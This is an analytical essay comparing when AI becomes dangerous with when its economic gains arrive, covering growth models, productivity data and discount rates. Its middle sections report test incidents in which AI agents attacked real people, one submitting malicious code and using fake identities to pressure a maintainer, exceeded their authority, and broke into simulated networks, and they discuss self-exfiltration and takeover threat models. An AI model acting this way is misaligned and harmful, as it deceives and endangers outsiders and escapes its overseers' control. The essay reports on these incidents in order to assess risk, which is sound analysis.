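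### Danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for the earliest starting point. METR, a research group that tests advanced AI, points out that a powerful AI, unlike a car in a crash test, can endanger the public while its developer is still testing it. Thieves could steal the model, or an employee could misuse it. While working as an agent inside the company, the model could also sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers.

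Theft is the hardest of these dangers to end. A company can stop customers and its own staff from using a model, but as long as it keeps the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that define the model), somebody may steal them. METR notes that governments require strong security at labs studying dangerous pathogens, long before anyone uses the research, and wants the same for developers of the most powerful AI.

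In July 2026 a test reached people outside the laboratory. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated computer networks. In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

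AISI counted 19 such actions. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July and contained it within about an hour.

The test conditions were unusual: AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, mistaken instructions also made the task look impossible within its intended limits. These errors can't fully explain the behavior, because the agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed.

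Another possible explanation is that the model thought the people were part of the simulation. AISI (2026) published a follow-up in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test and found that the model often did reason that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. This is a problem for the idea that organisations will learn which systems to trust by watching them in low-stakes settings, since a model's answers about harm may not predict what it will do.

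The incident doesn't quite show danger before release, because Anthropic already offered Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* explains. Narayanan and Kapoor could also fairly reply that AISI deployed the model by connecting it to the internet, and that a human check then stopped the attack. But if a few days of testing count as deployment, deployment can be very fast, and their argument no longer implies that society has decades to prepare. AISI adds that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

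AI companies have reported incidents too. Anthropic disclosed four, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Anthropic's model, Claude, to the real internet. OpenAI made its own disclosure on 21 July, and AISI compared the Mythos 5 case to it. AISI concluded from these cases and its own that harm may come from agents that exceed their authority during internal research, as well as from people who misuse public models. Martin writes that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means.

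These incidents were rare. Anthropic ran an automated scan of its records and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. Claude found no further cases as serious as the four. In AISI's case, the agents were allowed to use the internet and did not break out of the test environment. The summer's incidents are good evidence that testing can endanger outsiders when testers make mistakes, but weaker evidence that models can escape from careful testers.

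### Breaking into a hardened network

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. No model had beaten AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

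GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). This result gives 95% confidence that the true success rate under those conditions is above 78%. The median cost per run was $168, and the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Those conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company might notice an intruder within five hours and shut it out. The result shows what a model can do against strong defences that nobody is actively operating, which is probably the state of many real networks at night.

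The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has its safeguards on, so the capability existed before most people could misuse it. In the meantime, the public's protection depends on how good those safeguards are, how secure the weights are, and how long open models take to catch up. The NCSC responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) by warning that the progress of the best models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

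Capability also keeps growing after training ends. Goemans and colleagues show that a model can do more if its users give it more computing time, build better software around it, or combine it with restricted data. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have. A model that was safe when its developer tested it may become dangerous a year later without further training. The same model can thus become dangerous at different times for different users, and a criminal with a clever system might make it dangerous before the developer knows that this is possible.

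### What has happened outside the tests

No catastrophe has followed from any of this, but one quiet year provides almost no evidence about the size of small risks. The probability of a year without a catastrophe would be 99% if the hazard rate were 1% a year and 99.9% if it were 0.1%, so having survived the year should barely change anyone's view of which rate is right. Smaller harms are more informative because they are common enough to count.

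In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform cyberattacks and defences within months. Martin reported in September that software makers had since issued patches at record rates. Attackers exploit only some of the flaws that people find, but even if that share holds steady, the number of exploited flaws rises as people find more. If attackers exploit 1% of known flaws, for example, a doubling of known flaws from 50,000 to 100,000 raises the number exploited from 500 to 1,000.

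Damage wouldn't necessarily double in such a case, because a count of exploited flaws includes each one only once, however many criminals use it. Known flaws can also rise because defenders are doing good work, since they have to find a flaw before they can fix it. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the flaws at that time.

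Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers exploited known weaknesses, often used cheap open models, and could do nothing with their tools that a typical attacker couldn't do without them. AI had made ordinary attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

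This record suggests that the danger from misuse starts early, since attackers took up the technology within months, without waiting for the wider economy to reorganise. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that the attacks so far are of a familiar kind and that good security practice still stops many of them. The reports do not show that such attacks are on the way to becoming catastrophic.

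### Separate dates for separate dangers

Misuse, loss of control and systemic harm can begin at different times. Misuse by outsiders can begin on the day a model is released, or earlier if somebody steals it. Small-scale misuse in cyberattacks has already begun. A catastrophe would probably not happen until attackers could also carry out the physical steps that a biological weapon requires.

Loss of control has also begun in a minor form, if one counts agents that attack strangers to finish a test. Those agents were pursuing tasks that people had set, and they relied entirely on computers that people maintained. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing for a lasting AI takeover, because the machines an AI would need to keep running without people could come only from years of deployment. But an AI could cause a catastrophe before then.

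On this reasoning, systemic harm would come last, though specialists expect some of it quite soon. In a late 2025 survey, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 risks was to cause catastrophic harm within five years. If organisations and governments continued their existing practices, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance, the highest figure in the study's list of the most severe risks. Even with practical countermeasures, they put five risks above 10%. These included weapons and cyberattacks, but also the centralisation of power, and inequality and unemployment, which one would expect to grow with adoption.

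"Catastrophic" had a much lower threshold in that survey than in Jones's model. A million deaths would qualify, as would a financial loss of $100 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. The experts were mostly judging disasters from which humanity would recover. Their answers suggest that large harms of several kinds could come well before a 20-year benefit lag ends, but they can't be used as estimates of the risk the planner faces.

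The planner needs to know the total risk and how much of it comes early. With gamma = 2 and growth 20 years away, one percentage point of extinction risk today is as bad as about 1.4 points in 20 years. If half the risk falls today and half arrives with the growth, the cutoff is 2.7%, midway between the limits of 2.3% (all today) and 3.2% (all with the growth). Settling the date of the danger would therefore change the acceptable risk by less than half. The size of the risk matters more, since people's guesses range from almost nothing to well over 10%.

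### Observations that could settle it

More evidence could narrow this disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, the optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. They rarely disagreed about current facts. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, but Jones and Narayanan show the same pattern, since they agree that growth will be slow and differ over what has to happen before AI can do serious damage.

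For misuse, the best evidence would come from comparing losses from AI-assisted attacks with productivity growth. If losses rise sharply over the next few years while productivity hardly changes, the mismatch is real. Another test is the NCSC's warning in November, in *Cyber chief* (2026), that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. If there is no serious attack by late 2028, even though break-ins like those on Zero Energy have become cheap and widely available, defences are keeping up better than Jones fears. It would also help to measure how long hospitals and power companies take to install security fixes, and to compare that with the months that open models need to catch up.

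Loss of control is harder to observe safely. Testers could repeat the July experiment inside a properly sealed network, with better instructions and constant monitoring, to see how much of the behaviour remains. Companies could publish how often their agents exceed their authority in ordinary work, which would show whether good behaviour in tests carries over. How easily an AI could gain power also depends on how persuasive it is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The maintainer who refused the malicious code is one case in their favour. A model that could reliably persuade such people would remove one of the main checks Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

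They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk, because the true probability may be zero and research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The comparison is good, but it doesn't make the risk smaller in the meantime. Until the measurements came in, 2% was the right number to plan with. The comparison also shows why it is worth investigating a risk before making an irreversible choice, provided the investigation is safe. Astronomers could watch the asteroid without bringing it closer, but the most informative tests of a dangerous AI require somebody to build it first.

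The main sign of systemic harm is that people can no longer manage without the technology. A bank or ministry could switch off its AI systems for one day each year and record what stopped working. If the list grew every year while the economic benefits remained small, dependence on AI would be growing faster than the gains from it, and even the slowest kind of danger would be arriving before those gains.

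## How long the economic gains take to arrive

The mismatch that worries Jones lasts until economic growth speeds up, however early AI becomes dangerous. Economists who expect a long wait point to electricity and computers, which took decades to change the economy. Their critics reply that AI may itself be able to do the work that delayed those technologies.

### Why electricity and computers paid off late

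Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, and electrification took about fifty years to transform American factories and cities, as Jones notes in a passage that Conversable Economist quotes. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in 1990. Factory owners at first replaced only the steam engine, and the new electric motor still drove every machine in the building through one long overhead shaft. This saved a little fuel. The large gains came once they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then build on a single storey and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than half by 1920, but manufacturing productivity took off only in the 1920s.

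Computers followed a similar course. Large American companies were using them by the 1960s, but national productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. In his slides for the May talk, Jones gives the more recent example of driverless cars. They finished a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA more than twenty years ago, but people still drive most cars.

Measured productivity can even fall at first, a pattern Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company with 100 workers makes 100 units a day, then moves five of them to redesigning the business around AI. Output drops to 95 units, and measured productivity falls 5% because national accounts mostly don't count new procedures and training as investment. If the redesigned company later makes 110 units, its measured productivity rises 16%, which overstates that year's improvement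 because the earlier figure was too low. The three economists estimated that counting the uncounted investment associated with computer hardware and software would have put US productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017.

So weak productivity figures don't prove that AI is achieving little. They still matter to Jones's planner, because people can't consume a redesigned procedure. The goods the five workers would have made are missing from the shops, and their current work won't increase what people can buy until later.

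In the Fortune commentary *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) expects the productivity data to stay flat until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building with it. These companies resemble the factories David describes, which installed electric motors but kept the old drive shafts.

The precedents show how long people take to reorganise around a new technology, but not how long they would wait for 10% growth, because no earlier technology brought it. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet did not change that long-run rate.

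### A forecast built on seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti use the history of automation to estimate when growth might speed up. In their model, people or machines can do each task, and a company switches to the machine once it becomes cheaper. The company gains nothing at the moment it switches, because the two cost the same, but it gains afterwards because machines improve faster than people do. Machines' productivity at their tasks has grown faster than people's by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in US private business since 1950, and by at least 9.5 points a year in the computer industry since 1987.

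Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, with companies automating about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If companies had automated nothing new after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they had, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). The task count is the weakest part of the work because it relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they asked to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. They call this a "heroic measurement".

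To look ahead, they let automation feed on itself. Automation raises output, higher output pays for more research, and research improves the machines. A single number, Φ (phi), measures the strength of this feedback:

Φ ≈ [growth in people's productivity + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)] ÷ growth in output

Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1, but levels off at a higher rate if Φ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get 0.5% better each year at the tasks they still do and that output initially grows by 3% a year. With σ at 0.3, Φ is just under 1 at an automation rate of 1.7%, and about 2 at the computer industry's rate of about 4%.

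The historical figure is very close to the dividing line. An automation rate of 1.75% would put Φ at exactly 1, and if ChatGPT had overstated the rate by a factor of two, Φ would be below 0.6. We therefore can't tell from the model whether growth will eventually explode if AI continues past patterns, but the model does suggest that an explosion would be slow to arrive. In Jones and Tonetti's slides from January 2026, Φ was 1.4, and a simplified calculation still put infinite income 178 years away.

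### Income by date

The version of the paper dated 29 March 2026 has two scenarios. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The table compares projected income per person with what it would have been had growth stayed at its initial trend. It also includes the January slides and Jones's slides from May. The dates for the computer-industry scenario follow from the growth rates given with the incomes.

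| Scenario and version | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past patterns continue (January) | – | +4% | – | +19% |
| Past patterns continue (March) | – | – | – | +13% |
| Whole economy like computers (March) | 1.4 times | 2.4 times | 7.4 times | Infinite |
| Whole economy like computers (May) | 1.5 times | 3.2 times | 23.5 times | Infinite |

The 13% figure is probably too high for 2060. If growth climbed steadily from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, income would be only about 6% above trend in 2060 and 13% above it in 2075.

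Most of the change between January and March comes from σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti lowered it from 0.5 to 0.3, which makes the tasks that people still do a tighter constraint and reduces Φ from 1.4 to 0.95. In July, Bayesian Investor cited a later version in which σ is 0.2 and growth in the computer scenario reaches 13% by 2040. A lower σ alone would slow growth, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed other inputs too.

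These revisions matter less than the choice between the scenarios. A planner who is waiting for 10% growth will not have seen it by 2060, whether income is then 13% or 19% above trend.

### What the model may leave out

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model's building blocks would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. One objection is that the model assumes each new idea improves every task in fixed proportions, while real companies aim their research at their bottlenecks, where it is most profitable. But companies did this in 1950 too, so the historical automation rate already includes the results. The objection therefore holds only if AI makes such research more productive than it used to be.

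Coey thinks AI could plausibly make research more productive across the economy, since it can help scientists find earlier work, combine it and choose what to test. Jones and Tonetti assume ideas get so much harder to find that each time the stock of ideas doubles, society has to spend eight times as much on research to keep it growing at the same rate. If AI reduced that to four times, Φ in the scenario based on past patterns would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. That would be enough for an eventual explosion, but in the January slides, which use the same value, the explosion was 178 years away. More productive research would therefore not bring the gains soon by itself.

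Feedback from AI that improves AI could work much faster than the feedback in the economic model, which runs through national income and so depends on the whole economy producing more. An AI company can use a better AI model in its own research the next day. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that AI coding tools are already speeding up AI research. It also cites an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year.

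At that rate, AI would become 100 million times more efficient in 17 years. Computing power became about 100 million times cheaper over the past half-century, but the economy kept growing at its usual pace. Cheaper AI brings the economic gains sooner only if it can take over tasks that people still do, or make people much better at them.

Coey suggests adding a third kind of input to the model, AI workers, whose number companies can increase by investing, whereas the model's human workforce grows by 1% a year. Even if one treats a digital worker as just a machine that can do many tasks, its sudden arrival would break the model's assumption that companies switch to machines as soon as the costs are equal, and so gain nothing at the moment they switch. If an AI worker arrives at a tenth of a person's cost, a company that switches saves 90% at once. If the tasks AI takes over make up 10% of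 all costs in the economy, total costs would fall by about 9% as soon as companies had installed it.

AI may also help people with the tasks it can't do alone. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet Jones reports that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. In the model, people get 0.5% better each year at the tasks they keep. Each percentage point that AI tools added to this rate would raise growth by about 0.6 points immediately, since labour receives about 60% of income. That would be valuable, but AI would have to add more than ten points to the rate to bring growth to 10% this way.

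The March version, which came 18 days after Coey's post, partly answers these objections, whether or not Jones and Tonetti had them in mind. Its computer-industry scenario assumes that AI breaks with the past, without explaining how. Jones and Tonetti describe the two scenarios as extremes and expect the real transition to be a mix.

### Robots and self-reproducing capital

Bayesian Investor thinks even the faster extreme is too slow. His forecast of at least 30% growth by 2040 rests mainly on robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person, which he expects by about 2030. On his reading, the slower scenario implies that machines won't reach this level until the 2040s or later. He argues that σ will stop mattering once the remaining bottlenecks are inputs like energy instead of human labour. He also notes that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early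 to show what general-purpose AI can do.

Jones and Tonetti argue that some tasks may need people for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor disagrees, predicting that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that economic growth depends on.

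Even if he is right about the robots, manufacturers will still have to build them. If they make 100,000 capable robots in 2030 and double production every year, they will have made about 200 million by the end of 2040, somewhat more than the number of workers in the United States today. If they started with a million, they would reach that total about three years sooner. His date for fast growth is possible, but only if the robots are ready on schedule and factories expand at a pace that makers of large, complicated machines have rarely sustained for a decade.

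Models of explosive growth make a similar bet on timing. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which AI lets capital "self-replicate". Today an extra machine eventually needs an extra worker to run it. If machines could do everything, output would rise in proportion to the number of machines, and part of that output could go into building more of them. The economy would then grow at

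share of output invested × yearly output per unit of capital − depreciation

With Jones and Tonetti's inputs, an economy invests 20% of its output, owns capital worth 2.5 years of output, and loses 5% of that capital each year. If it were fully automated, its capital would produce 40% of its own value each year, and growth would be 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3%. Full automation alone is therefore not enough for explosive growth. To grow by 30% a year while investing 40% of its output, the economy would need capital that produced 88% of its own value each year. Reaching that level would take about eight years after full automation if machines improved at the computer industry's pace, or about nineteen if they improved at the pace of private business as a whole.

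GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, belongs to this family. Investment in computing power and better software determines what share of tasks AI can do, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model includes the cost of expanding quickly, so growth doesn't jump immediately. Its forecasts depend heavily on how much computing power it would take to automate every task, which nobody knows.

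Future Economist reports that Jones, answering questions after his Berkeley lecture, said technologists had been right about AI's development over the past few years. That record is a good reason to trust their predictions of what AI will be able to do, but a weaker reason to trust their predictions of when economic growth will follow, because the timing also depends on factories, power stations and companies far from the technology industry.

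### Use, revenue and output in 2026

Three measures of AI's progress in the economy can grow at very different speeds. Use is how many people and companies have tried AI, revenue is what they pay for it, and output is what they produce with it. Only output, and ultimately consumption, counts as growth in Jones's model.

AI use is already widespread but light. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of the companies used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled what a person did in those hours, it would add less than 4% to the output of a 40-hour week. Carollo and colleagues likewise find that most companies use AI lightly or not at all. Yotzov and colleagues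 note that estimates in recent studies differ by more than a factor of ten, so adoption figures deserve some caution.

Revenue has grown faster. According to Carollo and colleagues, the companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. But software is only about 2% of the economy, and a customer's spending on AI doesn't necessarily add to national output. If a law firm cancels one subscription to pay for an AI one and sells the same legal services as before, the AI company's revenue rises but national output doesn't. Revenue can also understate progress. If the price of a task falls by two-thirds while customers buy three times as many, revenue stays flat.

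Building data centres adds to GDP years before most of the benefits that are supposed to pay for them arrive. Carollo and colleagues find that the demand for memory chips and other inputs has raised prices enough to push up headline inflation. Consumers are therefore already paying for the first part of the J-curve through higher prices.

Most of the executives (89%) said that AI had not changed their company's productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, while those in America expected 2.25%, or about 0.7% a year. Academic forecasts cover a similar range. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.7 points. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains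 that the two forecasts use the same formula with different inputs. According to these forecasts, AI would make the economy about 1% or 7% more productive after ten years, which is far from transforming it.

The survey ended in January 2026, before the year's later AI releases, so it may understate what companies can now do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) has more recent figures, which show that American output per hour outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Optimists can also point to non-financial corporations, whose productivity rose by 5.0% in a year, and to workers' share of output, which fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. One would expect labour's share to fall if machines were taking over essential work.

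One quarter is poor evidence, however. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, a Reuters report, notes that the quarterly figures are volatile and that economists expect large gains from AI in the future. Over the full year, output per hour rose by 2.4%. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year. Carollo and colleagues think the national improvement mostly reflects factors older than generative AI, though they completed most of their analysis in June.

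The figures are hard to reconcile with the computer-industry scenario as Jones and Tonetti date it. Their simulation has income per person growing by 4.2% a year from about 2020 and by roughly 5% in 2026. Income per person and output per hour are different measures, but that doesn't explain so large a gap. If the economy follows this path at all, it hasn't started yet. In the March version, growth takes about twenty years to rise from 4.2% to nearly 10%, so even if the economy started on this path today, growth would not reach 10% until about 2046.

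The same data can't test the slower scenario, in which growth rises by about a hundredth of a percentage point each year. A single revision raised the latest annual figure by thirty times that amount, from the 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%. If AI's effect resembles electricity's, official statistics will look much the same for a decade as if AI had no effect.

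### Gains that arrive with the capability

Some of AI's benefits need no reorganisation. Carollo and colleagues cite the "recent apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. Mathematicians everywhere can use a proof as soon as someone has checked it. Someone who writes a program for personal use or gets a clear explanation of a legal letter also benefits at once. Official output figures leave out much of this benefit, particularly when the service is free.

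Hacking has the same property, which is why Jones expects some harms to come early. But an immediate benefit isn't necessarily large in his model, because the planner measures benefits by consumption. Engineers designed aircraft for decades without a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and a solution wouldn't by itself make flights cheaper.

In science, the speed of the gains depends on how much of the work is physical. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* describes research scenarios in which AI takes over all non-physical work, and scientific output doubles in some fields and rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics. Those multiples would follow if physical work took up half of researchers' time in the first group and a fifteenth in the second. Mathematics and computing may therefore be transformed years before fields that depend on laboratories,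 and most of what people consume depends on the physical world.

### A range for the lag

The next table shows how many years after 2026 growth would reach 10% under each of the main views. The date for Bayesian Investor assumes that the growth rate rises by the same percentage each year, from 2.4% today to his figure of 30% in 2040.

| View | Growth reaches 10% a year | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Investor | About 2034 | 8 years |
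| Whole economy like computers, on the model's own dates | 2035 to 2040 | 9 to 14 years |
| The same path, starting from today's economy | 2041 to 2046 | 15 to 20 years |
| Past patterns continue | After 2100 | More than 75 years |

Growth of 10% could arrive in less than ten years only if capable robots exist by about 2030 and the factories that make them expand very fast. It would take more than 75 years only if AI automated work no faster than earlier machines did, even though it can already do many kinds of work that they couldn't. A reasonable range for planning is ten to forty years, with a middle estimate of about twenty. Growth may never reach 10% if enough essential tasks always need people.

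The benefit lag runs from when AI becomes dangerous to when its economic gains arrive, so it can be shorter than the wait from today. If 10% growth came in 2046 but AI could not cause a catastrophe until 2036, the lag would be ten years. Small early gains reduce the loss from waiting without ending the wait, as in the version of Jones's model in which AI added one percentage point to growth from the start.

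The most useful new measurement would be the automation rate since 2023. Instead of asking a chatbot to reconstruct the history, researchers could follow a fixed list of tasks in a few hundred workplaces and record each year which tasks people still do. A rate that stayed near 2% would support the long waits, and a rise towards 4% across the whole economy would support the short ones. A rise should be visible years before it affects national productivity.

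Productivity growth would have to be unusually high to settle how long the gains take to arrive. It reached roughly 3% a year during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s and then faded, so a few years at 3% would fit another ordinary boom, but several years above 4% would be new. Yotzov and colleagues could also repeat their survey at the end of 2028, when the executives' three-year forecasts end. If American companies report gains of 10% instead of the 2.25% they expected, the lag is probably near the bottom of the range.

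For physical work, the test is whether robots can do unfamiliar jobs, in places nobody has prepared for them, at a lower cost than people. A robot that could rewire an old house in 2030 would be strong evidence for Bayesian Investor's view. EconoTimes reports that the economist Alex Imas and his co-authors see the ability to coordinate work within a firm as a second threshold, beyond competence at individual tasks. Electricity and computers were slow to produce gains largely because managers had to work out how to reorganise. If companies run largely by AI systems begin to take customers from established ones, those precedents will be a poor guide to how long the gains take.

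## Which discount rate to use, and what it does

If AI's economic gains are about twenty years away, their value today depends on the discount rate. Jones's planner discounts well-being at an effective rate (r) of 2% a year, but some people defend rates near zero and others defend 5%. With gamma = 2 and a 20-year lag, moving from 2% to either of these rates would make the planner accept less risk.

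### Three reasons to discount

Economists usually start from the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate on consumption = pure time preference + gamma × growth of consumption

The second term reflects growing wealth. An extra dollar matters less to richer people, so with gamma = 2 and 2% growth, future dollars lose 4% of their value a year even if nobody is impatient. Mortality is a separate reason to discount, because people may die before the dollar arrives. Jones's r of 2% combines time preference with deaths and births, so his planner discounts dollars at 2% + 4%, or 6% a year. At that rate, $100 in twenty years is worth $30 today.

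The wealth term applies to goods but not to lives. With gamma = 2, the dollar value of a year of life rises by a little over 4% a year as people get richer, which offsets the 4% discount for wealth. Using 6% for r would count growing wealth twice, once in the discount rate and once in the utility function. With a 20-year lag, this mistake would cut the acceptable risk from 2.3% to 1.2%.

Whether mortality belongs in r depends on whose well-being counts. A planner who cares only about people alive today adds the death rate to time preference. One who also counts everyone born later also subtracts the birth rate, which cancels the death rate in a stable population. With a 1% death rate, Jones's 2% therefore suits either a planner with 1% time preference who counts only the living, or one with 2% time preference who counts everybody in a stable population.

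### Counting the catastrophe twice

In the algebra, a hazard rate has the same effect as time preference, so it is easy to count AI's danger twice. Jones's planner already subtracts the one-time risk of extinction when valuing AI, so r should not include that risk again. r can include the risk of extinction from other causes, as Growiec and Prettner explain, as long as AI doesn't change that risk.

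If AI brings a danger that lasts as long as AI exists, the planner should add it to r only in the future with AI. Adding it in both futures would treat a world without AI as equally dangerous, so AI would look worthwhile however large the hazard was. If AI carries a permanent yearly hazard but no one-time risk, and gamma = 2, the planner breaks even at a hazard of 0.1% a year with immediate growth, and at 0.044%, or about 1 in 2,300, with a 20-year lag.

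If society fears extinction more than an equal risk of individual deaths, Growiec and Prettner suggest adding the difference to the discount rate. This has a similar problem, because in their own results a planner with a higher discount rate accepts an earlier extinction date. Greater fear of extinction would therefore lead the planner to accept earlier extinction.

### Smaller gains and a smaller loss

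A higher discount rate lowers the present value of AI's delayed gains, but also of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. The table shows the resulting cutoffs for gamma = 2 and AI growth of 10%.

| Effective discount rate (r) | No lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag | 40-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
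| 3% | 5.5% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

When the discount rate rises from 2% to 5%, the value of the future without AI falls by 61%, from 325 to 126. If growth speeds up at once, the gain from AI falls by only 54%, from 16.7 to 7.6, so the cutoff rises. The gain falls less because it is concentrated in the first several decades, whereas a catastrophe takes away well-being in every later year. The gap in well-being between the futures with and without AI is widest after about twenty years, then gradually narrows as ordinary growth brings everyone close to the same ceiling.

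With a 20-year lag, the same rise in the discount rate reduces the gain by 75%, from 7.5 to 1.9, and the cutoff falls. This rise in the rate lowers the cutoff when the lag is longer than about 5.6 years and raises it when the lag is shorter.

The cutoff for any combination of rate and lag follows from

cutoff ÷ (1 − cutoff) = 0.08 × r × exp(−(r + 0.02) × L) ÷ [(r + 0.10) × (6r + 0.14)]

The discount rate at which the planner accepts the most risk falls as the lag grows, from 4.8% with no lag to 2.6% with a 10-year lag and 1.9% with a 20-year lag. Jones's 2% is therefore close to the most favourable rate for AI if the gains take 20 years, though he didn't choose it for that reason.

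Near logarithmic utility, a higher discount rate lowers the cutoff even when growth speeds up immediately. With gamma = 1.01 and no lag, the cutoff is 47% at a rate of 1%, 35% at 2% and 20% at 5%. Well-being has almost no ceiling in this case, so much of the gain lies far in the future, where discounting removes most of it. Growiec and Prettner write that more patient people would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their figures support this when gamma is 1. With gamma at 1.5 and AI growth at 30%, the acceptable risk rises from 0.08% at a discount rate of 0.2% to 0.28% at 3%, so patience mostly makes the planner more cautious.

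### As the rate approaches zero

A perfectly patient planner with gamma = 2 still sees only a limited gain from faster growth. Without discounting or a lag, 10% growth forever adds 40 units of well-being per person, which is less than seven years of life at today's standard. But the loss from extinction is unlimited if humanity would otherwise survive indefinitely, so the cutoff falls to zero as r approaches zero.

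Jones shows that even an immediate singularity doesn't change this. With gamma = 2, his formula for the cutoff becomes

cutoff = (1/7) × r ÷ (r + 0.02)

This gives 7.1% at a rate of 2% and falls towards zero with r.

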